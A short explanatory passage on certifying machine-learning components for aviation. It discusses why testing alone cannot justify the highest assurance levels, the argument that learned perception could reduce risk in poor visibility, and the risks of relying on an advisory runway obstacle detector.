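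Testing alone cannot justify the highest levels. Aviation rules aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a company would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate that with 95% confidence. That much testing is impossible for conventional software too, so authorities rely on a process in which people trace, review and test every part of the code. A learned model lacks the evidence this process produces, which is the strongest reason for a ceiling.

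The main argument against a ceiling is that conventional software can't do everything. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) name perception in poor visibility as a task that conventional engineering can't readily solve. EASA acknowledges that some uses of AI reduce risks in ways that conventional methods could not. If pilots sometimes fail to see an obstacle on a foggy runway, forbidding an imperfect detector may lead to more deaths than allowing it.

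Designers can avoid part of this conflict by using the learned component only as an additional aid, such as a runway detector that warns the crew of an obstacle while existing instruments guide the landing. But if pilots or other systems start to rely on the warning, its failure becomes more dangerous, and the detector may need a higher assurance level than EASA currently accepts.
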